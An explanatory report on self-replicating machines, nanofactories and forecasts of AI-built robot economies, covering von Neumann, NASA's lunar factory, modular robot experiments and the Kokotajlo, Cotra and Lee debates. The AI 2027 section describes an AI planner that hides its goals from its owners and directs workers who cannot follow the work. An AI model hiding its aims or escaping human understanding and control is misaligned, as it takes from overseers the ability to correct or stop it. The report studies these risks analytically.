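# Who Would Build Self-Replicating Robots and Nanofactories, and Could People Follow the Work?

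## Self-replicating machines, nanofactories and what counts as building them

A self-replicating system is a set of machines that together can make all the machines in the set. For example, a workshop with a lathe, a furnace and a robot arm may be able to build a second workshop even if none of those machines can copy itself alone. Researchers have studied such systems since the mid-twentieth century, at first as a problem in logic, later as a way to start industry on the Moon, and since the 1980s also as a way to manufacture goods molecule by molecule. Nobody has yet built one that starts with raw materials and runs without people.

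Two scenarios for how such systems might arrive recur in discussions of advanced AI. In one, people build the factories, which then produce machines that AI systems control. In the other, autonomous robots build factories that make more robots, until even the designers of the first robots no longer understand what the later ones are building. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected that by 2040 robots would have the skill to design and build automated factories and use them to make better robots. His forecast could be right whether or not people could still understand the factories.

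A seed is the first set of machines from which a self-replicating system grows. Closure is the share of its own parts, materials and energy that the system can supply for itself. An imported part is one the system cannot make and must get from outside, such as a computer chip. Engineers call these "vitamin parts", according to Freitas and Merkle, because people too reproduce without making their own vitamin C. Most of the machines discussed here are macroscopic robots, which are robots of ordinary size made by ordinary manufacturing. A nanofactory, which so far exists only as a proposal, would build products, including more nanofactories, by placing molecules exactly.

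### How a machine can make a copy of itself

In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1951), the mathematician John von Neumann answered the old objection that a self-replicating machine is impossible in principle. According to the objection, a machine needs a description of itself to build its own copy, but the description is part of the machine, so it must contain a description of the description, and so on without end. Von Neumann imagined a machine in a reservoir where about a dozen kinds of elementary parts float in large numbers, and the machine has to assemble its copy from these parts.

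The machine contains a constructor, A, which builds any machine whose description it receives as an instruction, and a copier, B, which duplicates any instruction. A control mechanism, C, runs these in order: A builds what the instruction describes, B copies the instruction, and C puts the copy into the new machine, which it then releases. Von Neumann called this assembly D, so D = A + B + C. He then wrote an instruction, I(D), that describes D, and inserted it into D to get the complete machine, E. When E runs, A reads I(D) and builds a new D, B makes a second I(D), and C joins them to make another E.

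There is no infinite regress, because I(D) describes only D, the machine without its instructions. E uses the same instructions twice: the constructor follows them, and then the copier copies them. Von Neumann added that if the instructions describe D together with another machine F, the system reproduces itself and also makes F. If F is a solar panel, the system is, in outline, a factory that makes both solar panels and more factories.

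The machine in this scheme does not need to understand what it builds. That understanding lies with whoever wrote the instruction. In the discussion after von Neumann's talk, Warren McCulloch, speaking for psychiatry, said he envied von Neumann for having a blueprint of what his machines were supposed to do and how, since psychiatrists had to deal with a machine that came without one. Engineers would be in the same position as those psychiatrists if their factory were built to a design that no person wrote.

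The scheme also depends heavily on which parts float in the reservoir. Von Neumann admitted that his list of parts was a compromise, and that he could have cut it to a single part by making that part do enough. Freitas and Merkle recount that participants in a later NASA study gave the extreme example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another robot, complete except for the fuse. According to *More Recent Developments*, a chapter of a history of self-replicating machines, the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse treated this dependence systematically in 1967. He gave the name *Rahmen*, or frame, to everything outside the machine that it needs to reproduce, and measured the machine's autonomy by how complicated the frame had to be. He suspected that the most practical design would leave control in the frame too, and conceded that people might then hesitate to call the machine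 self-replicating.

### Closure and the lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, NASA ran a ten-week study of automation in space. According to Freitas and Merkle, the agency's head, Robert Frosch, wanted the study to cover self-replication, and four participants, including Freitas, left their group to work on it. Frosch was interested because of a growth calculation suggesting that a self-copying factory might take under 20 years to finish a job that would take a fixed factory 6,000. The four designed a plant that would dig up lunar soil and make more of itself, and their chapter appeared in NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982). NASA's next leaders did not fund the plan.

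The seed was to weigh 100 tons and produce its own mass in a year. It comprised mining and paving robots, a chemical plant to separate the soil into elements, casting and laser-cutting equipment, assembly robots, a roof of solar cells and a central computer. The team began by assuming the 100-ton figure. Freitas and Merkle explain that it matched what NASA could plausibly land on the Moon and resembled figures from earlier studies, and that many of the subsystems already looked hard to shrink. When the team added up its list of components, the total was between 63 and 146 tons, roughly consistent with the assumption.

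Freitas and Merkle point out that the 1980 team aimed for 100 per cent closure in materials, parts and energy. The range of 90 to 96 per cent, which is easily mistaken for the study's target, comes from earlier work on space manufacturing, which did not aim at replication. The team did not insist on full closure for information, so people on Earth might continue to direct the factory. The team also thought a builder might save money by stopping at 90 to 95 per cent and shipping the rest from Earth.

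The saving follows from what the team called the extraction ratio, the number of kilograms of soil the factory must process for each kilogram of machinery. For a single element, the ratio is its share of the machinery divided by the product of its share of the soil and the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team set at 0.93. Aluminium makes up 6.8 per cent of the soil, so if machinery is one-tenth aluminium, the ratio is about 1.6. Copper makes up 14.4 parts per million, so machinery that is one per cent copper needs about 750 kilograms of soil per kilogram. The element with the highest ratio sets the ratio for the whole factory. NASA's team found that full closure required a ratio of 2,984 with a mix of 84 elements modelled on American industry, but 45 with its own reduced list of 18 elements. All the mixes passed 90 per cent closure at ratios between 2 and 14.

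These percentages measure mass, so they make a design look more self-sufficient than it is. In the copper example, a factory that processes 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery obtains about 2 per cent of the copper it needs. It still scores 99 per cent closure, even though it has almost no copper for its motor windings.

Computer chips are difficult for a self-replicating system to make because a chip plant uses many tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of product. Freitas and Merkle quote George Friedman's remark that microelectronics is therefore at the top of everyone's list of imported parts. The NASA team still included a chip plant in the seed. Freitas and Merkle give its mass as 7 tons, from an appendix to the study, while the study's summary table lists 3 tons for electronics. That gap is consistent with the team's description of its component values as crude estimates.

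Each machine that fills a gap in closure needs parts, which may open new gaps. The team stated that the list of parts settles at a finite size if making each part calls for fewer than one new kind of part on average, and grows forever if it calls for more than one. For example, if a design starts with 1,000 kinds of part and each calls for half a new one on average, the additions run 500, 250, 125 and so on, and the list stops at 2,000. Nobody has measured the real average for a compact factory, and according to NASA's report, the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown". Metzger and colleagues (2013), in *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, later estimated that as little as 12 tons would have to be landed on the Moon over about 20 years. They got below 100 tons by starting with a system that could not yet replicate and that people would operate remotely.

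One system with full closure already exists. Friedman observed that all the factories of the United States together can evidently produce more factories, since new factories come from existing ones. People run that system, but Freitas and Merkle argue that an economy which makes all of its own structure counts as self-replicating whether people or computers control it. This report adopts that usage, so the open problem is how far engineers can shrink the system and how many people they can take out of it. Freitas and Merkle also offer computer viruses as proof that replication can be controlled fully automatically. This is weak evidence about factories because, as in the earlier example of the robot and the fuse, people have already done most of the making. A virus only copies a file on hardware that they built and connected.

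### From assemblers to nanofactories

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, K. Eric Drexler pictured self-replication at the molecular scale, with "replicating assemblers" that would build products, including more machines like themselves. Freitas and Merkle reprint a passage from that period with an estimate of how fast a replicator could copy itself. A replicator made of a billion atoms that places a million atoms a second would take a thousand seconds, about as long as a bacterium in good conditions. The imagined replicator floats in a bottle of chemicals, a setting close to von Neumann's reservoir.

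The image frightened people, and "grey goo", the name for runaway replicators, came to dominate public discussion of the subject. Drexler later blamed a misreading of the book for making molecular manufacturing taboo in the United States for a decade. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix set out a different design. Their paper's abstract, reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators*, describes nanofactories that would not need to move about, use natural resources or mutate, and that could be used without autonomous self-replicating nanomachines. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) also called such systems simpler and more efficient.

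The inventor Ray Kurzweil suspected that the change was largely political. In the blog post *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*, one of Drexler's colleagues at the Foresight Institute acknowledges that the change was politically convenient but defends it on engineering grounds. A free-living replicator must carry its own design, find its own fuel and contain all the tools needed to copy itself, as well as those for its task. A fixed factory can keep the design and controls in one place and leave them out of its products, much as bone marrow makes red blood cells that cannot divide. The post relies on assumed build times, so it shows why a factory could be the better design but not how much better.

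Drexler's phrase "non-self-replicating" can mislead. A nanofactory could still make another nanofactory, and the blog post foresees "super-factories" that make factories under human control. Drexler also tried the word "autoproductive", which Freitas and Merkle find opaque. They describe the same systems as self-replicating, but with something essential removed for safety. The machines might have to receive every instruction by broadcast, or depend on a part that only an outside supplier makes. On that reading, Drexler gave up the independence of individual machines but kept the whole system's ability to multiply. The protection then lasts only until someone restores the missing piece. Whether anyone can build a nanofactory at all is a separate dispute.

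### What robots have copied so far

Robots have assembled robots for decades. In January 1981, the Japanese firm Fanuc opened a plant where industrial robots made other robots, supervised by about 100 people. That plant failed commercially, but Freitas and Merkle describe a successor, opened in 1998, where a two-armed robot with a vision sensor and six force sensors assembled smaller robots. They call these robots "effectively" self-replicating, with the important condition that the robots are given parts.

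Laboratory work has moved towards robots made of a few identical modules, which makes them easier to copy. For *Robot Metabolism* (2024), Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues built bars 28 centimetres long, each with its own motors, batteries and magnetic connectors, at a material cost of more than $200 apiece. Six loose bars joined into a triangle and a three-pointed star, which merged into a flat shape, crawled off a ledge and folded up into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick. A person steered all of this from a keyboard, and needed practice. Over 37 attempts the team changed the course, for example by shifting and tilting an obstacle and flattening the carpet, and after the final adjustment the first tetrahedron formed on the sixth try. To test how much the steering mattered, the researchers simulated 2,000 runs with random commands. The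 flat shape formed in 44 per cent of the runs, but the tetrahedron never formed.

In the experiment that comes nearest to replication, Wyder and colleagues used a finished robot to help assemble another. The first robot reached down through a slot, lifted a group of loose bars and held them while they closed into a new tetrahedron. This worked in three of ten attempts once the team had settled on a setup. The first robot had seven bars and the new tetrahedron had six, so the robot had not copied itself.

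Proper copies came in October 2026 with *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from the same Columbia University laboratory. Each module had two motorised joints, a battery, a small computer and magnets at both ends. Five modules formed a robot called a seal. It docked with five spare modules one after another, the spares folded into a second seal while still attached, and a programmed sequence of movements pulled the two apart. A three-module robot did the same with three spares. A person again chose every step and turn, and judged by eye whether the magnets had connected. The researchers report one success for each shape and have not tested whether a copy can make a third robot. The NASA team had called for that test in its development plan and named it a fertility test.

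Freitas and Merkle outline the NASA team's approach in three stages, which can serve as a scale for these results. At the first stage, a computer directs manipulators that assemble another computer and another set of manipulators from finished subassemblies. At the second, the machines work from chips, motors, bearings and gears. At the third, they also build the machines that make those parts. The Columbia robots assemble finished subassemblies, but a person directs them, so they have not quite completed the first stage. Other projects aim at self-replication but have not yet reported achieving it. *Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly* (2025), for example, describes an inchworm-like assembly robot designed so that a starter robot should eventually be able to assemble more. Wyder and colleagues expect that human engineers will not be able to maintain the growing numbers of robots, and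 conclude that robots must learn to maintain themselves. Their experiments do not test that prediction.

### Five jobs in building a factory

The first seal moved the modules to build the second, but a graduate student could fairly claim the credit. Samuel Butler explored the same puzzle in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote. He argued that machines do reproduce, even though people make them do it, since nobody denies that red clover has a reproductive system just because it needs bumblebees to set seed. The astronomer Robert Jastrow later called people the reproductive organs of the computer. Whether machines have been reproducing for two centuries or have barely begun depends on whether we count the people who build them as part of their reproductive system.

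The puzzle goes away once we separate the activities that "building" covers. Building a factory involves at least five jobs: deciding that it should exist and what it is for; designing it; directing the work by telling the builders what to do next; doing the physical work of digging, lifting, fastening and wiring; and approving or owning the result, with the right to run it, sell it or shut it down. One party can do all five jobs or share them with others.

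NASA's proposed lunar factory already allowed for several ways of dividing the work between people and machines. Its computer might only relay commands from operators on Earth, run the routine work under human supervision, or run everything. Freitas and Merkle note that people might even live inside the factory and help it multiply. The machinery would be much the same in each version, but who directs it would differ, and in the inhabited version people would also do some of the physical work.

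A hypothetical plant on Earth makes electric motors for robot arms. Usually, a company decides to build such a plant, its engineers design it, site managers direct the work, construction crews build it, and the company owns the finished plant.

In another version of this example, an AI system designs the plant, and everything else stays the same, including the managers and crews. The AI's layout of winding machines beats every layout the engineers have tried, for reasons they cannot work out. The managers and crews know where each beam goes but cannot say why.

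The AI system could also direct the work by sending instructions to each worker's phone, such as to bolt a frame to a plate or pull a cable through to the next room. This is AI-directed human labour, physical work that people do on step-by-step instructions from an AI system. The arrangement also makes it easy to split the job among firms that never meet. One firm might pour an unusually flat floor while another wires cabinets labelled only with numbers. Every worker can describe their own task accurately, but none of them knows that the plant will make motors or who wants them. A passer-by would say that people built the factory, which is true of the physical work.

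Robots could instead take over the physical work while people do everything else. Engineers would design the plant, robots would build it, and inspectors would compare each stage with the drawings. Or machines could do nearly all of the work. An AI system might find that motors are in short supply, design a plant, direct the robots that build it, and send the company's board a forecast of output, and the board would vote yes. The board members would own the factory and might truthfully tell a newspaper that their company built it, though no person in the company designed it, did any of the physical work or could explain it.

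### The four cases

People can follow a construction process if they can say what the builders are doing, why they do it that way, and what the product is for. No single person can do this for every part of a large project, so the test applies to a group who can piece the answer together. Following is a matter of degree, but a yes or no is enough for a first sorting. "Human-built" and "machine-built" are clearest when they refer only to the physical work, with the other four jobs named separately whenever they matter. Under these conventions, the motor plant can fall into any of four categories.

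| | People can follow the work | People cannot follow the work |
|---|---|---|
| **People do the physical work** | Crews build the plant to their own company's design | Crews assemble an AI system's design without knowing its reasons or its purpose |
| **Machines do the physical work** | Robots build the plant to engineers' drawings | Robots build a plant that no engineer can explain |

The usual contrast is between people who build factories for AI-controlled machines, at the top left of the table, and robots that build factories beyond their designers' understanding, at the bottom right. This comparison changes two things at once, so anyone alarmed by it cannot tell whether the alarm comes from losing the physical work or from losing the understanding. It is also easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other. A video of robots assembling robots, for instance, shows that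 machines do the physical work but doesn't show whether people understand it. The Columbia seals belong at the bottom left, where a machine assembles the parts and the person at the controls knows exactly what it is doing and why.

Better robots move a factory down the table. Better AI design moves it to the right if people accept designs they cannot explain, and this requires no robots. Many factories could therefore reach the top right while machines are still too clumsy to build anything larger than a seal. Crews there could stop the work by staying at home, but might see no reason to. At the bottom left, engineers could see precisely what was going wrong but would need some means other than a strike to stop it.

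## How people would build the first robot factories, and how long they would be needed

In one widely read forecast, the first robot factories start in car plants, and people do most of the physical work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described this forecast to Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025. *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published earlier that year, describes much the same events and gives dates for them.

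Both versions start after a company has built superintelligence, an AI system much better than the best person at every cognitive task. Nobody has built one yet. Such a system could design many machines but would have very few robots to build them, so it would need people.

### From car plants to robot plants

Kokotajlo expects the company to buy car factories, or partner with their owners, and convert them. He picks car plants because the industry already makes millions of vehicles a year from parts and materials that he thinks are similar to a robot's. The converted plants would make some humanoids, but also mining robots, construction robots, driverless vehicles, machine tools and equipment for processing ore. The aim is to produce a set of machines that can build more factories.

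At first, the company would pay millions of people to work in special economic zones, areas where a government relaxes its usual rules. Many would know nothing about construction. An AI system would watch through each worker's phone, explain where every part goes, and correct mistakes as they happened. Kokotajlo calls such a worker a "moist robot".

In *AI 2027* the zones appear in 2028, in the ending where the United States and China keep racing. Each government fears the other's weapons, so both waive regulations and let an AI system act as central planner. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI come for the very high pay. They take instructions through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Some of the new factories make weapons or consumer goods, but most of the capacity is used to expand production. By the end of the year the zones produce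 a million robots a month.

Of the five jobs in building a factory, people here do the physical work and have formal power to approve it. The AI system designs the factory and directs the work. It still needs permission for high-level decisions, but officials almost always accept what it recommends. According to the AI Futures Project, workers are coached through every detail because the designs are generations ahead of existing ones. People would therefore build the first robot factories without being able to follow the work, even at the start of construction. In this ending the AI system also has goals that it hides from its owners, and workers could not discover them from instructions for individual tasks, such as tightening a bolt.

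The zones would depend on the outside economy for materials as well as labour. Kokotajlo and Lifland, in notes to *AI 2027*, expect trade with the human economy to matter most at the beginning, when the robot economy needs shipments from outside and has plenty of old equipment to strip for materials. Ore would come from human-run mines until AI systems found new deposits, perhaps on the seabed. The system would therefore start with low closure, and people would supply the many parts it could not make.

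Kokotajlo and Lifland use a rough calculation to show that a fully robotic economy might reproduce itself in less than a year. They start with the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. Tesla's Shanghai factory has 4.5 million square feet, so at the same weight per square foot it would weigh about 590,000 tons, and probably less, because a tower needs stronger supports. The factory makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, so it produces 1.5 million tons of cars a year, at least two and a half times its own weight.

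The calculation ignores closure. A car plant gets its steel, glass, tyres and chips from other factories, and the calculation leaves out the weight of those factories. A ton of car is also easier to make than a ton of the presses and robots used to make it. The result shows that assembly plants handle a lot of material quickly, but not how long the whole chain of suppliers would take to copy itself.

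### The wartime comparison

*AI 2027* bases the speed of the conversion on the Second World War, when American car factories switched to aircraft and production of bombers and other planes grew by orders of magnitude. In its scenario, the conversion to robots goes about five times faster because a million superintelligences are managing it. Kokotajlo adds the recent example of Ukraine, which was making several million drones a year by 2025, up from what he guesses was a few hundred at the start of its war with Russia.

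Kokotajlo bases the factor of five on differences between managers. The best industrialists seem to be much better than the very good ones, and he infers that human ability in this area is not close to any limit. If Elon Musk can build up an industry twice as fast as other leading industrialists, he argues, a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. That gives a factor of four, and the group guessed five overall. Kokotajlo says they had no data on this. The example also depends on Musk being personally responsible for SpaceX's lead over its rivals, though money, timing and staff may explain part of it.

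Rodriguez was not convinced that money and rivalry would be enough. She pointed out that companies leave many profitable things undone because of lobbyists, regulations and the time people take to get used to anything new. Kokotajlo agreed that such obstacles would slow things down "enormously", and said this was why the conversion takes a whole year in his scenario. He thought the wartime figures already include these delays, since the wartime planners faced them too, and that a superintelligence would get through them faster.

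That answer works for delays that better management can shorten, but concrete takes about as long to cure however well a project is managed. Kokotajlo asked critics to name a particular bottleneck, such as a mineral in short supply, and reported that none he had looked into came close to changing the forecast. But the forecast could also fail because of many ordinary delays that have to happen one after another, even if no single delay is decisive.

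The comparison also holds only if governments act as they do in wartime. Kokotajlo thinks they will, because a country without a robot industry would lose wars to a country with one, and because investors who had made a fortune from superintelligence would gladly pay for robots. When Rodriguez asked whether leaders would see it that way, he replied that their superintelligent advisers would tell them. He would prefer that governments made a deal. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), his team has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for a verified agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. The team gives that plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

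In *AI 2027*, AI systems become better than people at all AI research in August 2027, and the zones are busy about a year later. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research was later, at the end of 2028. If the gap is still about a year, the factories would now arrive around the end of 2029.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gives a much shorter version in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025). He supposes that people have to make the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way", but that those robots could then run the entire supply chain, from digging up minerals and driving trucks to operating factories, and could build more robots, chip plants and data centres. In that case, he concludes, the rate of progress would be "quite different". He gives no date for the million, though he says elsewhere in the essay that robots able to build other robots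 "aren't that far off".

In Altman's version, people build robots by existing methods, so they could presumably follow the work, and nobody coaches them by phone. His version then goes directly from a million robots to a supply chain run entirely by robots. In Kokotajlo's version, people and robots work side by side while the robots' share of the work grows. How long that period lasts depends on what happens when robots can drive the trucks and run the factories but cannot do some other jobs, such as fixing a pump at the bottom of a mine.

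### When people would no longer be needed

In early 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests AI systems, proposed a milestone for the end of that period. She calls it self-sufficient AI, meaning a set of AI systems, chips, power supplies, factories and robots that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The machines would have to repair power lines and replace worn-out buildings. Eventually they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips.

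Whether an AI population is self-sufficient depends on what people have installed as well as on what AI can do. If AI systems were capable of running power stations but people still did the work, the AI population might not survive without them. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because the industry sells little directly to consumers, likes new technology and could buy up suppliers that were slow to automate. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten, by early 2036.

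Cotra explained this view in an interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours. She expects AI systems to do any remote computer job better than the best human expert, probably in the early 2030s. Those systems could then use human physical labour to build themselves robots. Perhaps a year or a couple of years later, the robots would run and repair the chip factories and gather the raw materials. In her account, as in Kokotajlo's, people build bodies for AI systems that already outthink them. Her ten-year forecast depends heavily on AI systems surpassing human experts by the early 2030s.

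People could stop being necessary long before they stopped being useful. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra separates three thresholds, which a made-up example can illustrate. Suppose that the chip plants, power stations and robot factories behind AI produce 100 units a year, and would produce nothing without people. They would reach adequacy when the machines alone could produce something, even 3 units. They would reach parity when losing the AI systems would reduce output more than losing the people would, for instance to 30 units rather than 40. They would reach supremacy when output would rise if the people left, for instance to 102 units, because working with people would reduce output by more than they added.

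AI has already reached supremacy in chess, since a person who teams up with a strong chess program can only agree with its moves or make them worse. Cotra uses the term "AI production supremacy" for the same condition in everything that goes into making and running AI systems. She expects it to follow once AI has overtaken people at AI research and manufacturers have built enough robots. Barely self-sufficient AI would come well before that, at roughly the adequacy stage. People may not notice when it arrives, because no company would hand its factories over to machines that could barely run them. Cotra also expects an ambiguous period when a few people still do odd jobs and no one can tell how much the machines depend on them.

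### Hands or brains

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks all this will take far longer. He debated Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, which Clara Collier moderated for *Asterisk* magazine in 2026. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at under 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

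Lee has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots, and his scepticism comes largely from watching them. Six years before the debate, he visited a university campus where small wheeled robots from the company Starship delivered lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, but he suspects that the engineers still had to make the robots more reliable, that people had to maintain them, and that delivering lunch did not earn much.

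Cotra pointed out that manufacturers already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but that these robots are not very useful. She leans towards thinking the problem is their AI rather than their bodies, as she does for self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots useful almost at once, and people would not have to invent a new machine before mass-producing it.

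Lee thinks the bodies fall short as well. The human hand has many touch sensors and moves very precisely, and picking something up without crushing it is harder for a robot than dancing. Collier cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that engineers lack the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot on it. She also gave the usual reply, which is that a robot hand might use other kinds of sensors, just as self-driving cars make up for cameras that are worse than eyes by adding radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Cotra asked whether someone could build an excellent hand for $100 million. If so, robots lack good hands because making them isn't yet profitable.

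Results from Google DeepMind in 2026 give some support to each of them. In July the company released Gemini Robotics 2, an AI model that controls robots. The Robot Report's *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control* (2026) describes the model operating a five-fingered hand with 22 independent movements on a humanoid called Apollo 2. According to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the robot unscrewed a light bulb in 92 per cent of attempts but screwed one in only 36 per cent of the time. It succeeded 44 per cent of the time at tying a rubbish bag and 40 per cent with a ziplock bag. A different robot with simple grippers did better, succeeding 74 per cent of the time at general picking and placing, 79 per cent at sorting tools into kits and 90 per cent at precise insertion.

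The hand and the grippers did different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it fits Lee's view that fingers are a weak point. It does not show whether the problem is the hand or the model controlling it. One test would be to have a skilled person operate the same hand by remote control. If the person could screw in the bulb, the hardware would be good enough and the problem would be the model.

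Four months later, Google DeepMind's Carolina Parada announced a successor in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) that the company tested it on more than 200 tasks. The success rate rose from an earlier model's 0 per cent to 93 per cent at closing a toolbox lid, from 29 to 75 per cent at taking down a hanging mug, and from 0 to 52 per cent at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. If the robots themselves stayed the same, better software produced all of these gains, as Cotra's view would predict.

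Lee's long forecast doesn't depend much on how good robots' hands are. Late in the debate he said that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could probably do most tasks, even if people had to redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs. He worries more about whether the robots would be cheap and reliable.

### Repair, and how many robots it would take

Lee said a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. A human body can work for 10, 20 or 30 years. Cotra asked him to imagine that everyone agreed humanoids were as good as human bodies and that production was doubling every year, and asked whether forecasters should then extrapolate that growth, as they do for solar panels. Lee accepted this for manufacturing, where costs fall predictably as output grows, but not for reliability. He said Waymo's driving software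 handled 99 per cent of situations correctly ten years ago, and it proved very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 per cent.

Cotra imagines humanoid production doubling every year. If manufacturers make 10,000 this year, the total built at that rate would pass one million after six years, 20 million after ten, 100 million after thirteen and a billion after sixteen. Cotra thinks that millions of bodies could sustain an AI civilisation of reasonable size, and this growth would supply them within her ten years. Lee speaks of 100 million or a billion robots, and allows 10 to 20 years to produce them once a good prototype exists. The two could therefore accept the same growth curve and still disagree by a decade, because they differ on how many robots are needed and on whether today's humanoids count as the start of the curve.

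These totals assume that no robot wears out. If each robot lasted only a year, the working stock would be about half the total built, and production would need one extra year of doubling to catch up. If each lasted a week, the stock would be about a hundredth of the total, and catching up would take nearly seven years. Repairing the robots would shorten the delay, but until robots can do the repairs, every large fleet of unreliable robots needs a large staff of people to do them.

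Published trials give little idea of how long humanoids last at work. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a team of humanoids from the Chinese firm UBTech that lifted boxes, assembled parts and checked quality at the carmaker Zeekr's factory in March 2025. It was the first publicly known group of humanoids to work as a coordinated team in a complex industrial setting. The account notes that none of them stopped to rest or drink, but it doesn't give how often they stopped for repairs.

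### The work left over

Lee argued that a humanoid makes no sense for most factory tasks today. A simpler robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and tougher, and can do 90 per cent of the job if a person puts the box of parts next to it. He expects automation to reach 95 or 99 per cent of a job while companies keep hiring people for the rest. A plant that automates 99 per cent of its labour and then grows a hundredfold employs as many people as it did before.

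Fixed machines already do much of the work inside some factories. A commentary in China-US Focus describes "dark factories" that can run without human labour, such as the carmaker Chang'an's plant in Chongqing. It notes that they are appearing before fully adaptable humanoids exist. This fits Lee's expectation that specialised equipment will do most of the automating. Dark factories are weaker evidence that people have become unnecessary, since a factory with no workers inside can still depend on people to dig its ore, deliver its parts and repair its machines.

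In a recent trial, robots did work close to the task that Lee expected people to keep, getting the right parts to the right place so that other machines can use them. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Apollo 2 humanoids worked on active Mercedes-Benz production lines at Kecskemét in Hungary and Sindelfingen in Germany. They took metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put each into the right container. One AI model kept track of the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The success rate was 96 per cent.

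At a 96 per cent success rate, people still have to catch the robot's mistakes before they reach a car. If the rate applies to each bracket, a robot that handles 500 in a shift gets 20 wrong. Google DeepMind calls the trial a proof of concept and did not disclose how many attempts it covered, how long they took or how fast the line was moving. The news report *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) quotes Jeff Cardenas, the head of Apptronik, which makes Apollo 2. He said that performance improved markedly after a few weeks of post-training, which is further training for a particular use, and dropped only slightly when the robots moved to the real line.

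These humanoids work in the kind of plant that Kokotajlo would convert, but they help make cars. Fanuc's 1998 plant, described earlier, is closer to his scenario because its robots assembled other robots, though only from parts that they were given. Neither case covers the whole process from ore to finished robot. Lee expects that even with good machines in place, people will still carry parts to them, repair them and unload the self-driving trucks.

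Outside factories, the work left for people is also spread across the planet. Lee's examples include logging, climbing telephone poles to replace cables and squeezing through crawl spaces to connect fibres. If a product needs something from a mine in Chile and a robot can do 99 per cent of the work there, a person still has to be at the mine for the last 1 per cent. Collier added that companies have a strong incentive to automate chip plants but much less incentive to automate each of the thousands of obscure trades that supply them.

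Cotra's answer is general-purpose robotics. Programmers once automated intellectual tasks one at a time, starting with arithmetic and later chess. Then companies trained models on a very broad range of text, and the models learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time. She expects physical work to follow the same pattern. Nobody would then need a business case for developing a robot just to climb telephone poles, because robots already working in warehouses could climb them too.

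The Google DeepMind results show some progress towards this. One model attempted more than 200 tasks, including tying bows on gift boxes and transferring liquids with a pipette. But Apptronik still spent weeks on extra training for the model. That is a small expense for a car line that runs all year, but for a repair needed twice a year in one mine, the training would probably cost more than sending a person.

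### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and the textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without ever having written it down. AI systems that had read every textbook might have the same difficulty restarting the plants.

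Cotra replied that companies will have trained AI systems on this knowledge before the people are gone, because automating a chip technician's work is profitable. She also said that AI systems may become so good at learning that they could work out the missing knowledge by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first.

Lee questioned how profitable it would be to replace the people who work in chip plants. He supposed that the plants have already automated most of their routine tasks and employ people largely because machines sometimes break. Replacing those people would save their salaries without making the plants run much faster. Cotra argued that the profit would come from building more plants, because AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the advanced ones, can supply. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, and added that the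 hardest part of building them in America might be moving the Taiwanese experts' knowledge there.

The thought experiment removes all the experts on one day, so it is a strong objection to scenarios in which AI systems lose their human helpers suddenly and soon. It is a weaker objection to Cotra's forecast, in which machines and experts work together for years beforehand. AI-directed labour could speed up the transfer of the experts' knowledge to machines. A camera on a technician's head would record what she does when a machine malfunctions, as long as she is still employed and agrees to wear it. Sorting brackets in a car plant hardly tests this transfer, because the task requires little specialist knowledge.

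### A thousand people or tens of millions

Cotra suggested a weaker standard than full self-sufficiency, one that might matter sooner. She asked Lee about an AI population kept going by a thousand people doing unskilled physical work. They would wear cameras and earpieces, and AI systems would tell them what to do, so none would need to be a chip engineer.

Lee agreed that something like this could come a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. But he thought a thousand workers was far too few and suggested tens of millions. With enough willing workers, he said, an AI model could run a whole society. He hopes that people would not put up with it, but they may or may not be able to refuse.

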